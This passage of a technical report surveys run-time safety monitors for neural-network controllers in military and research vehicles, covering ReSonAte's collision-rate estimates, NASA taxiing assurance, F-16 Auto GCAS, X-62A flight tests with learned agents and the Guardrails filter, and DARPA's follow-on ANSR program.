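ReSonAte's estimates are only as good as its barrier probabilities, which Hartsell and colleagues mostly obtained from simulation. To study how well the network handles other vehicles, they ran 300 scenes in which a vehicle was the only threat, while the weather and faults varied. For each monitor reading, they counted how often the top event followed and applied Laplace's rule of succession:

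P(barrier succeeds) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of scenes with that reading, and k is the number in which the barrier failed. If a monitor reported blur in 50 scenes and the barrier failed in 12, the estimate would be 1 − 13/52 = 75%.

The network's success depended on seven readings: a blur alarm and an obstruction alarm for each of three cameras, and the output of a monitor that compares images with the training data. The six alarms alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenes would provide fewer than five per combination. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each reading separately and combined them. With their independence assumptions, the formula for n readings is

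P(b | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(b | s₁) × … × P(b | sₙ) / P(b)ⁿ⁻¹

P(b) is the barrier's overall success probability, and each s is one reading. If the barrier succeeds 90% of the time overall, 70% with a blurred camera and 60% with an obstructed one, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 47%.

This greatly reduces the data needed, but the assumptions can fail. If the overall success rate is 80% and each of two favourable readings raises it to 95%, the formula gives 113%. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the independence assumptions cannot both be true for those readings. Ruchkin and colleagues similarly criticise ReSonAte for needing either data recorded from all the monitors together or strong independence assumptions.

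Two other choices may affect the results. The team used the same probabilities for pedestrians as for vehicles because the network recognized both about equally well. The team also assumed that ReSonAte would have exact data on the environmental conditions, whereas a real vehicle would have to estimate the rain or the visibility from its sensors.

The vehicle does not repeat any of this analysis during operation. *ReSonAte*'s successor, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes storing the estimated probabilities in lookup tables, so the software only has to find the right entries and calculate the rate.

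### How well the estimates matched collisions

Hartsell and colleagues compared estimated and actual collisions in 608 runs of the simulated car. They varied the clouds and rain and added faults such as blurred, obstructed or overly bright images. Runs with higher estimated collision rates had more collisions on average, and the estimates were fairly close to the actual rates up to about one estimated collision per minute. Above that, ReSonAte overestimated the number of collisions.

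They also tested whether a changing estimate predicted the results better than a fixed one. For the fixed estimate they used the true average across all runs, 0.829 collisions per minute, which engineers could not have known in advance. The log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a model makes the observed results, was −740.7 for the fixed rate and −709.8 for ReSonAte. The difference of 30.9 is strong evidence that the changing estimate contains useful information. Averaged over the 608 runs, however, ReSonAte made each result only about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. It is better at showing which conditions are dangerous than at predicting whether a particular run will end in a collision.

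The validation data may also have overlapped with the data used to build the estimates. According to the paper, the team generated 46 scenes, used a few of them to estimate the probabilities, and validated on 46 scenes. If these are the same scenes, ReSonAte was tested partly on scenes used to estimate its probabilities.

A larger limitation is that the simulated car crashed about 50 times an hour. A vehicle fit for service would crash very rarely, so simulations would provide few failures from which to estimate the probabilities. If a barrier never failed in 300 scenes, Laplace's rule would still put its failure probability at 1 in 302. An estimate of one in a million would take about a million scenes without a failure. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future work steer the simulations towards these rare failures and estimate the probabilities from the resulting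 biased data.

ReSonAte took only 0.3 ms per calculation, but the monitors that supplied its inputs increased the time for each cycle from 24 ms to 217 ms on a powerful desktop computer. A car travelling at 10 m/s would cover more than 2 m in 217 ms.

For the BlueROV2, the team used 350 simulated scenarios to estimate the probabilities. An obstacle within 30 m counted as a threat, and one within 5 m as the top event. In the published run, one thruster fell to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the software rebalanced the thrusters. The estimate moved in the right direction, but Hartsell and colleagues had not yet compared these estimates with actual collisions, so their accuracy was unknown.

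Ruchkin and colleagues did make such a comparison for their simulated underwater vehicle, using a simulator whose exact model of motion they did not know. The product of their two monitors' confidences differed from the observed frequency of safety by 11 percentage points on average, and the estimate from logistic regression differed by 8. Their monitors predict safety over the next 30 seconds, so these figures do not measure ReSonAte's accuracy, but they give an idea of the error that remains even after calibration.

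### A running assurance measure for the taxiing aircraft

The SGT researchers at NASA's research park calculated the probability that Boeing's taxiing aircraft was currently within a safe distance of the centreline, rather than a long-run collision rate. Asaadi and colleagues had a method for estimating the error of the camera network alone, but an accurate network does not guarantee that the aircraft follows the line. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) therefore modelled the whole system in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*.

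Their model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. It divides the aircraft's true sideways position into nine intervals and calculates a probability for each from four sources:

- the probabilities for the previous moment
- the camera network's earlier estimates of position and heading, which determine how the aircraft steers
- the current image, which a separate set of 280 decision trees converts into probabilities for each position
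- a monitor that detects images unlike the training data.

The assurance measure is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, summed over seven intervals. If the probability that it is further away reaches 30%, the claim that it is taxiing safely no longer holds. Asaadi and colleagues used their industry partners' engineering judgment to set this threshold, to balance safety against unnecessary stops. The software uses the measure and a simple model of the risk of leaving the runway to choose whether to continue, slow down or stop.

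The model also forecasts two seconds ahead, in six steps of a third of a second each. An aircraft that passes the 2 m limit would take about that long to leave the runway. The forecast gives the system some warning, but an aircraft braking at 2 m/s² from 5 m/s would need 2.5 seconds to stop.

The team tested the measure in a flight simulator, with camera networks trained in different conditions. The table compares the measure with using the camera network's position estimate alone. A violation is a moment when the aircraft is more than 2 m from the line. The false alarm rate is the share of safe moments that the method classifies as violations.

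| Test conditions | Violations detected: camera network | Violations detected: assurance measure | False alarms: camera network | False alarms: assurance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

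The first three rows use a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two use a different network. In the overcast midday test, the camera network recognized almost none of the violations, while the assurance measure detected nearly all of them, but it also gave false alarms in a fifth of safe moments. In the clear late-morning test, the assurance measure missed one violation in five.

Asaadi and colleagues call the validation "admittedly not exhaustive". They built the model from about 37,000 images and used none of them in the tests, but they don't report the number of test images or violations for each row. The measure also relies on the same camera as the network it checks, unlike the GPS monitor that Collins Aerospace used.

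The 30% threshold may be too lenient when the model's estimate is very uncertain. Asaadi and colleagues say that the model's probabilities become uniform in unfamiliar conditions, which they consider a cautious response. But if all nine intervals are equally likely, the probability of being beyond the 2 m limit is 2/9, or 22%. This is below the threshold, so the claim would still hold although the model's output would give no information about the aircraft's position. Engineers could avoid this by also requiring the probability to be concentrated in a few neighbouring intervals.

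Asaadi and colleagues say their measure differs from an ordinary monitor because it expresses confidence in a safety property, combines several sources and predicts the near future. Their measure reflects the current moment more closely than ReSonAte, which would estimate the same collision rate for two cars in the same weather with the same monitor readings, even if only one was approaching an obstacle. But ReSonAte covers a wider range of causes, including radar faults and failed barriers, and engineers can trace a high estimate to the barrier responsible.

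The two teams also differ on how much of an assurance case should change during operation. In ReSonAte, a high estimate of risk can immediately invalidate a claim in the argument. Asaadi and colleagues prefer to update only the numerical measure during a mission and revise the written argument between missions, since the argument is mainly meant to convince people. Their approach seems more practical for an underwater vehicle, which must act on a warning long before anyone on the surface can review the argument.

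## Air Force and Navy research on run-time assurance

The Air Force had a run-time assurance system in service almost three years before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed with Lockheed Martin, takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. It monitors a human pilot and has no learned components. AFRL has also worked on similar protection for neural networks and has tested the two together on small drones. When learned software flew a full-size fighter, however, the main safeguards were a set of flight limits from the 1990s and a pilot who could take over.

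### Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues describe the incident in their tutorial on run-time assurance. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned the pilot just above 11,000 feet and, at about 8,000, told him to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The descent had averaged more than 900 feet per second, a speed at which an aircraft covers 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

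The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS.
2. It searches a digital terrain database for the ground around the aircraft and along its projected path.
3. It predicts whether the aircraft will hit that ground.
4. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

According to AFRL, the recovery starts "at the last instant". To wait that long, the system has to predict how much height the recovery will use. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45° and 400 knots (206 m/s) and takes one second to roll level. It loses about 146 m during the roll. In a 5 g pull, gravity cancels roughly 1 g, which leaves 4 g to curve the path upwards, so the radius of the curve is

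r = v² / 4g ≈ 1,080 m

and the height lost in the pull is r(1 − cos 45°), or about 316 m. The whole recovery uses roughly 460 m. In a 60° dive at the same speed, it uses about 720 m. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for steep dives or would interrupt pilots who fly low on purpose.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the Auto GCAS designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system waits until after a pilot would have pulled up, so it should rarely interrupt a pilot who is in control. Air Combat Command likewise lists a requirement that the system activate only when a collision would otherwise occur. False alarms matter because pilots can turn the system off. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to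 do so.

Putting collision prevention third implies failing to prevent some collisions in order to avoid unnecessary interventions. A monitor that adds a margin for every uncertainty, as in the braking example with wet pavement, prevents more collisions but intervenes unnecessarily more often. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

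The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in autumn 2014, on F-16s with digital flight control computers. By 2023, Hobbs and Li credited it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same count. The AFRL page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an earlier total. These counts don't measure how often the system activates unnecessarily. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing F-16 components for the system in March 2026.

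Auto GCAS could protect an F-16 from a neural network's mistakes as it does from a human pilot's, since it needs no information about how the pilot makes decisions. But its monitoring task is fairly easy because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one simple manoeuvre is usually enough to avoid it. A network that flies near other aircraft also needs protection from moving hazards.

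### From adaptive software to neural networks

AFRL was already studying the more general problem when Auto GCAS entered service. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (2013), Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues argued that engineers could not test adaptive software in every possible state before fielding it. They saw run-time assurance as a way to rely less on such testing. Koutsoukos later worked on Vanderbilt's image monitors for Assured Autonomy.

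The study credits the original concept of run-time assurance to Lockheed Martin and Barron Associates, a small research company, and notes its similarity to Simplex. It then asks four questions:

- Which algorithms can guarantee safe limits?
- How can engineers turn them into software that switches controllers safely during operation?
- How can the system still meet its timing requirements?
- How can modelling and simulation speed up development?

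The study illustrates the first question with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The researchers compute a region of starting positions that lead to a conflict for each of three manoeuvres by one aircraft, which can fly straight on, turn left or turn right. Where all three regions overlap, none of these manoeuvres prevents the conflict, so a monitor has to intervene before the aircraft reach that overlap.

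Timing is a question because the monitor shares the aircraft's computers with other software. Engineers may put the monitor in a separate partition so that a fault in the untrusted software cannot corrupt it. The monitor's data must then travel between partitions, which adds traffic to the system bus. Many flight-control systems also run three redundant channels, and the monitor has to work with all of them. Clark and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet developed a common framework for autonomous vehicles.

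*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes another effort that Clark managed, a three-year project at Barron Associates. The team assumed that untrusted software could appear at every level of control, from stabilizing the aircraft to planning the mission, and placed a monitor at each level. Schierman, the principal investigator, defines these monitors as contract checkers. During operation, each one checks the kind of contract that Collins Aerospace used in its design model. Near the control surfaces, a contract may limit the tracking error, and at the mission level it may be a rule in temporal logic.

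Suppose a route planner keeps an aircraft 200 m from restricted airspace, assuming the autopilot stays within 50 m of the route. A monitor on the autopilot can check the aircraft's distance from the route. If it exceeds 50 m, the planner's guarantee no longer applies, even though the planner worked correctly.

In *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (2016), Gross, Clark and colleagues applied formal methods to a small satellite's pointing system. They proved that the outputs of the verified controller, the decision module and the complete system never violate a set of safety properties. Those properties describe the actuators' limits, so the proof rules out excessive commands but does not show that the satellite points in the right direction.

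### Have Leash, a learned autopilot in formation

Neural networks became a central concern of this work. In an article from Air Force Materiel Command, AFRL's researchers describe run-time assurance as a "safety wrapper" that gives a higher level of assurance. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, examined what such a wrapper would need on a full-size aircraft. Their example was a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a human would fly the lead aircraft and a network trained by reinforcement learning would bring a wingman into formation with it. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft.

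Analysts use the method, systems theoretic process analysis, to find unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For each command, they ask whether it could cause harm if a controller gave it in the wrong situation, failed to give it, gave it too early or late, or applied it for too long or too short a time. For instance, a correct command to turn away from the lead aircraft is useless if it comes too late. They then describe how each case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

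The design has three layers of protection:

| Layer | What it checks | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Distance to the lead aircraft and the boundary of the test area | Changes the network's command as little as possible |
| Envelope protection monitor | The wingman's own flight state, such as speed and angle of attack | Disconnects the network and filter and gives control to the safety pilot |
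| Safety pilot | Both of the filter's conditions, formation rules, other traffic and anything unexpected | Takes control |

The filter has to work within the limits of the other two layers. Otherwise the envelope monitor or the pilot would end the test before the filter could act. As in the braking example, the filter also needs a larger margin at higher closing speeds.

The team also wrote formation rules that the software does not strictly enforce. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and stay at or below the lead's altitude, so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. Between 300 and 100 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second, so that the approach takes at least 20 seconds and the pilot has time to notice a problem. The network learns these rules in training, and the pilot watches for violations.

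The team identified loss of GPS as one of the common causes of danger. Without GPS, the wingman could come too close to the lead or leave the test area. Both of the filter's checks depend on position, so this one fault could disable both. The envelope monitor would not detect the danger because it checks how the wingman is flying, not where it is. The pilot would then be the only remaining safeguard. The test plan makes the pilot's job easier by allowing flights only in daylight and clear weather, with the lead flying planned manoeuvres.

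The analysis produced requirements but no flight data. An earlier Air Force test, Have Raider, shows how cautiously engineers treated automatic protection at the time. A conventional autopilot flew the VISTA through the same kind of manoeuvre. The aircraft's automatic system for avoiding midair collisions only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot provided the protection.

Researchers from AFRL and several universities and companies later designed a filter for the two hazards in the Have Leash plan. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) combined collision avoidance and geofencing in one control barrier function. An aircraft has to roll before it can turn, so a filter that reacts only to distance may fail to use the roll control. The researchers therefore built the function in stages,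 from position to velocity to roll angle. They tested the filter in simulation, including on a detailed model of an aircraft's motion.

The proof by Molnar and colleagues does not account for the limits of the aircraft's controls. They instead tuned the filter so that its commands stayed reasonable in the simulations. The omission is serious for a real aircraft, because the guarantee fails if the filter commands a faster roll than the aircraft can achieve.

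### Inspecting a spacecraft with a drone

AFRL tested neural networks and a safety filter on real hardware, using drones in place of spacecraft. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that fly one spacecraft around another to inspect 99 points on its surface. A four-propeller drone copied the inspecting spacecraft's path in an indoor laboratory, at 1:65 scale in the main experiments.

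The team trained 20 networks by reinforcement learning and selected four. Training rewarded them for inspecting points and penalized fuel use, but did not enforce any safety limits. The filter therefore had to provide all the protection. It enforced four kinds of rule:

- The spacecraft must stay at least 10 m from the other one, with enough room to brake.
- It must stay within 1,000 m.
- Its speed in metres per second must not exceed 0.2 + 0.00205d, where d is the distance in metres.
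- It must not exceed 1 m/s along any axis.

The spacecraft started about 48 m away, where the third rule limits its speed to 0.3 m/s, well below the fixed limit of 1 m/s.

In the team's open-loop runs, the network and filter used the state of a simulated spacecraft, which the drone followed. In closed-loop runs, they used noisy measurements of the drone's position. The table shows the three experiments that the team ran both ways.

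| Controller | Filter | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Off | It inspected almost all the points within 350 seconds, then kept circling to find the rest | Thrust fluctuated rapidly, and the path drifted towards the laboratory wall |
| Conventional controller that aims at the other spacecraft | On | The simulated spacecraft stopped at 10 m, but the drone crossed the boundary | Both crossed the boundary, then settled around it |
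| Neural network | On | The filter often reduced the speed, and the spacecraft missed some points but used less fuel | The path again drifted towards the wall |

The filter prevented the collision that the conventional controller would have caused, but it did not keep the drone strictly outside the 10 m boundary. In the open-loop run, the filter received no data on the drone's real position. At this scale, 1.5 cm of drone drift corresponds to 1 m of spacecraft drift, so small errors were enough to cross the boundary. Using real measurements did not solve the problem because they were noisy. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a stricter filter that accounts for such disturbances.

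A second filter, based on the drone's own motion, kept the drone from hitting the laboratory wall in both closed-loop runs with the network. The spacecraft filter could not have done this because it had no rule about the wall.

Dunlap and colleagues also flew three experiments with the other networks, two of them with the filter on, and the drone generally followed the simulated path. They did not count the filter's interventions or repeat each run enough times to estimate a failure rate. The experiments show that a network trained without safety limits can still be useful with a filter on, and that measurement error can weaken the filter's guarantee.

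### What protected the X-62A from its learned agents

Learned software first flew the X-62A in late 2022, in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which used dogfighting to test autonomous flight. Agents developed by EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the aircraft (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023 an agent flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

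The aircraft's automatic protection came from its "safety trips", which the Air Force had proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that they check more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, who has to complete the recovery. The trips use the same mechanism as the envelope protection monitor in the Have Leash plan, which Hobbs and colleagues classify as run-time assurance.

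Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He said the trips made each test no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The school deliberately left the trips unchanged when it installed the learned agents.

This independence was valuable because the agents changed constantly, and the same trips covered every version. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the team sometimes revised flight-control software within a day.

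The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports the same for the earlier flights, when two pilots were on board. Neither gives the number of automatic trips, so this does not show that the agents always stayed within the limits.

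A pilot may not have been able to prevent every kind of accident. Kohler says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in nose-to-nose engagements. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, which leaves a pilot very little time to recognize a bad manoeuvre, take control and turn away. Limits on the X-62A's own motion would not necessarily prevent a collision either, since an aircraft can stay within them while flying towards another one.

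The team took precautions to reduce this risk. The original simulations had no rules to stop an agent from overloading the aircraft's structure, so the developers added them before live testing. The team began live flights only after the agents were routinely safe in simulation, and started the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres. These precautions made unsafe commands less likely, but they are not monitors. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. That claim is hard to compare with the results of other tests without the norms or the recorded distances.

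### The Guardrails flights

In September 2024 the X-62A flew tests of a more sophisticated automatic safeguard, a filter called Guardrails, this time with a human pilot giving the commands. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the filter, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

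Guardrails deals with the limits of the controls by predicting a manoeuvre the aircraft can actually perform. Its backup is a level turn of up to 180°, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. The software simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It also checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

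u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The parameter β determines how close to a limit the backup takes effect. If β is 0.01 per foot, the backup contributes less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and all of it at zero. At 100 feet, if the pilot commands 0.5 g to descend and the backup commands 2 g, the aircraft receives about 1.06 g, which is close to level flight.

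This method needs less computation than filters that solve an optimization problem. But λ depends only on the aircraft's state, so the filter can alter a harmless command when the aircraft is near a limit. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails began to act relatively far from the altitude floor and listed this as something to improve.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights. In many of them, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

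| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but moved gently up and down near the limits |
| Boundary of the test area | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew alongside the boundary |
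| Boundary and altitude floor | Descended towards both at once | The aircraft banked to about 60° and pulled up |
| All three kinds of limit | Tried to violate them several times in ten minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the boundary and above the floor, with small excesses in load |

Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100%. This is fair for altitude and position, but the load slightly exceeded its limits, which shows a weakness in the model. Guardrails protected the load limits by restricting the command. This assumed that the aircraft's response would rise smoothly to the commanded value without passing it, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated and overshot that value. Engineers could correct this with a stricter command limit or a better model.

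The gentle oscillation near the altitude limits occurred because the pilot and the backup were pushing in opposite directions and the balance between them kept changing. A filter that gave the backup more control would have reduced the motion, but the team chose to leave the pilot some authority.

A learned agent can also fly the X-62A, and the formula works the same way for any source of commands, but the pilot's attempts may not include the kinds of mistakes a network would make. In Dunlap and colleagues' experiments, for example, noisy measurements made the network's thrust commands fluctuate rapidly. Testing Guardrails with a learned agent would show how well the blending handles such commands.

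### Sensors and missile evasion

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes the X-62A as the state of the art but notes that it did not yet use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The HAVE HEAT program partly addressed these limitations. ExecutiveGov reports that its agents used live data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept another aircraft. A related effort, HAVE HOLIDAYS, integrated new modular technologies into the X-62A's mission computer.

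Live sensors are another source of error. If an agent mistakes a different aircraft for its target, it can fly a smooth path towards that aircraft without approaching any of the limits on speed, load or angle of attack, so the safety trips would not activate. Detecting that error requires a monitor on the sensor data or an independent source of the target's position, as in the taxiing experiments.

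*Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, February 2026) described tests of missile-evasion software. As before, test pilots on board could disconnect the agent. The aircraft was due to receive a radar, which would let testers examine how agents identify threats and respond with simulated missile fire. Those decisions are harder to monitor than compliance with a flight limit because a safe response depends on whether the agent has identified the other aircraft correctly.

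### Navy applications

The Air Force studies mention one application in naval aviation, aerial refuelling. Molnar and colleagues list it among the tasks in which run-time assurance has shown promising results, and Singletary and colleagues also cite that research. Neither study describes the monitor, the aircraft or the measurements, so the two do not show how the Navy's approach compares with the Air Force's. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also works for the Navy, took part in the X-62A flights, but DARPA lists it as the developer of an agent, not a monitor.

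Aerial refuelling also differs greatly from the Navy's underwater work, such as the Defense Innovation Unit's Project AMMO on target recognition. A monitor for a target-recognition network could warn an operator, reject an uncertain image or change the vehicle's route, but only changing the route would give it control over the vehicle's movement. To compare such a monitor with the ones Vanderbilt built for underwater vehicles, engineers would need to know what it checks, whether it runs on the vehicle, how often it raises false alarms and what happens after a warning.

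## How far the monitors moved toward fielded use

Public documents do not show an Assured Autonomy monitor in any vehicle that a military unit operates or that the military is buying. The program's most realistic tests put monitors on a Cessna in flight and on an Army ground vehicle. Researchers received its tools, and later DARPA work used some of its methods. In 2026 the Air Force signed production contracts for uncrewed combat aircraft and the AI software that flies them, but its public descriptions do not mention a monitor on a learned component.

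### Five levels from simulation to service use

This section compares the monitors on a five-level scale. At the first level, a monitor is tested on a simulated vehicle. At the second, it runs on a research vehicle owned by a company or laboratory. At the third, it runs on a military vehicle or aircraft in a developmental test supervised by engineers. At the fourth, a military procurement program has contracted for it, and at the fifth, units in service use it.

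The table places each of the main designs at the highest level that public evidence supports. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of one of these designs, a monitor for small uncrewed boats, on the Charles River near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Level | Monitor | Platform | Date | Published evidence |
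|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Vanderbilt's image monitors | Driving simulator | 2020 | No misses in 92 heavy-rain episodes and at most two false alarms in 108 normal ones |
| Simulation | Collins Aerospace's position monitors | Taxiing simulator | 2020 | Safe runs with badly trained networks, but no false alarm rate |
| Simulation | SGT's assurance measure | Taxiing simulator | 2020 | 80–100% of violations detected, with false alarms in 0–20% of safe moments |
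| Simulation | Berkeley's decision-tree monitor | Taxiing simulator | 2021 | Example runs only |
| Simulation | HRL's safety net | Simulated MRZR | 2021 | Worked with a simple vehicle model that did not fit the real vehicle |
| Simulation | Pennsylvania's combined confidence | Simulated underwater vehicle | 2021 | Predicted safety better than either monitor alone |
| Simulation | Vanderbilt's thruster monitor | Simulated BlueROV2 | 2021 | Unfinished missions fell from 27 to 6 out of 60 |
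| Simulation | ReSonAte | Simulated car and BlueROV2 | 2021 | Higher estimates went with more collisions in 608 car runs |
| Simulation | NASA's rule-based monitor | Taxiing simulator | 2024 | No detection or false alarm rates |
| Research vehicle | Vanderbilt's reachability monitor | One-tenth-scale car | Undated | Demonstration without collision counts |
| Research vehicle | Assurance software of Boeing's partner teams | Small aircraft on the ground | By 2020 | Avoided an obstacle and stopped for a camera fault, but the number of runs is unpublished |
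| Research vehicle | Collins Aerospace's collision-avoidance monitor | Cessna 208 in flight | 2021 | Four kinds of test case, but no error rates |
| Research vehicle | AFRL's spacecraft filter | Indoor drone | 2024 | Prevented a simulated collision, but the drone drifted across the safety boundary |
| Research vehicle | Boat monitor of Mahesh and colleagues | Small boat on a river | 2024 | Predicted the boat's possible positions in real time despite thruster faults and added drag |
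| Developmental test | HRL's monitor of departures from a model | Army MRZR | By 2020 | Ran on the vehicle, but its detections are unpublished |
| Developmental test | Guardrails | X-62A with a human pilot | 2024 | 14 test points, with small excesses in load |
| Developmental test | Safety trips | X-62A with learned agents | From 2022 | The number of automatic trips is unpublished |
| Acquisition program | None publicly described | – | – | – |
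| Service use | Auto GCAS | F-16 with a human pilot | From 2014 | 13 pilots saved by 2023 |

HRL's MRZR monitor is the hardest to classify. Army engineers tested it on a military vehicle, but the tests were for research, so a stricter reader would put it one level lower. The entries near it have other limitations. The X-62A's safety trips predate the learned agents by more than two decades, and Guardrails and Auto GCAS have so far protected aircraft flown by human pilots. No entry in the table combines a military platform, a learned component and published counts of how often the monitor was right.

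### The tools portal and the Joint AI Center

DARPA planned to distribute the program's toolbox through two routes, according to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*. The first was an online platform for researchers who work on cyber-physical systems, alongside the program's own website. The second was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's office for spreading AI through the armed forces. The briefing's abstract describes the toolbox as released through the first route but only "planned" for the second.

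It is unclear whether the second release happened. The plan may have lapsed in 2022, when the program was due to end and the Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Military program offices would have been more likely to notice a release by the center than one on a research site. But a release would show that engineers could obtain the tools without showing that anyone had installed a monitor.

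The briefing also lists workshops, design studios and a competition for tools that verify neural networks. The competition had some influence outside DARPA. Cofer describes a 2023 project by Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) whose test case was also one of the competition's problems, predicting the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment. That project concerned formal methods for use before operation, not monitors.

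The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) published its entry for Assured Autonomy and *LINC* (2022), an entry for another DARPA program, on the same day in May 2022. Neither entry contains a test result or a decision to adopt anything.

### ANSR and the cost of frequent fallback

In June 2022 DARPA assessed what Assured Autonomy had achieved as part of *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, its invitation for proposals to a program of the same name. DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It also noted that although run-time assurance keeps a vehicle safe, frequent use of the fallback "compromises the ability to accomplish the mission".

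Suppose a mission needs two uninterrupted hours and the monitor triggers the fallback at random, on average once every 20 minutes. The probability of finishing without an interruption is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400. Raising it to 90% would require an average of about 19 hours between interruptions. Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, but if most of the alarms are correct, the only safe solution is to improve the network.

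DARPA argued that retraining was the only available repair and that it did not reliably remove defects. Berkeley's experiments with TaxiNet support the second claim, since retraining on extra pictures of one problem area made the aircraft perform worse overall. Through its ANSR program, DARPA therefore aims to change the learned component itself by combining a neural network with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations or small programs.

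DARPA sketched one way to train such a system, in which the software first adjusts the network to fit the data. It then searches for a combination of known equations or program parts that reproduces the same data, and uses the result to guide the next adjustment. The software repeats both steps until the symbolic part stops changing. The symbolic part could also help monitors, because engineers can check a network's answer against an explicit rule more easily than against millions of weights. For a system that tracks traffic, one rule might be that a parked lorry cannot vanish between two pictures.

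The planned demonstration was a reconnaissance mission over a crowded city, in which the vehicle would get no outside help and a human would supervise any use of its payload. Collins Aerospace joined ANSR with a project called NeuroSPAR. Cofer's outline of the project includes contracts between components, monitoring during operation and dynamic assurance cases, all of which Assured Autonomy had also developed. This is the clearest case of people and methods moving from Assured Autonomy to ANSR.

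Neither DARPA's invitation nor Cofer's outline includes monitor results from ANSR. In August 2024, *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* described the program as still in its early stages.

### LINC and the uncrewed boats

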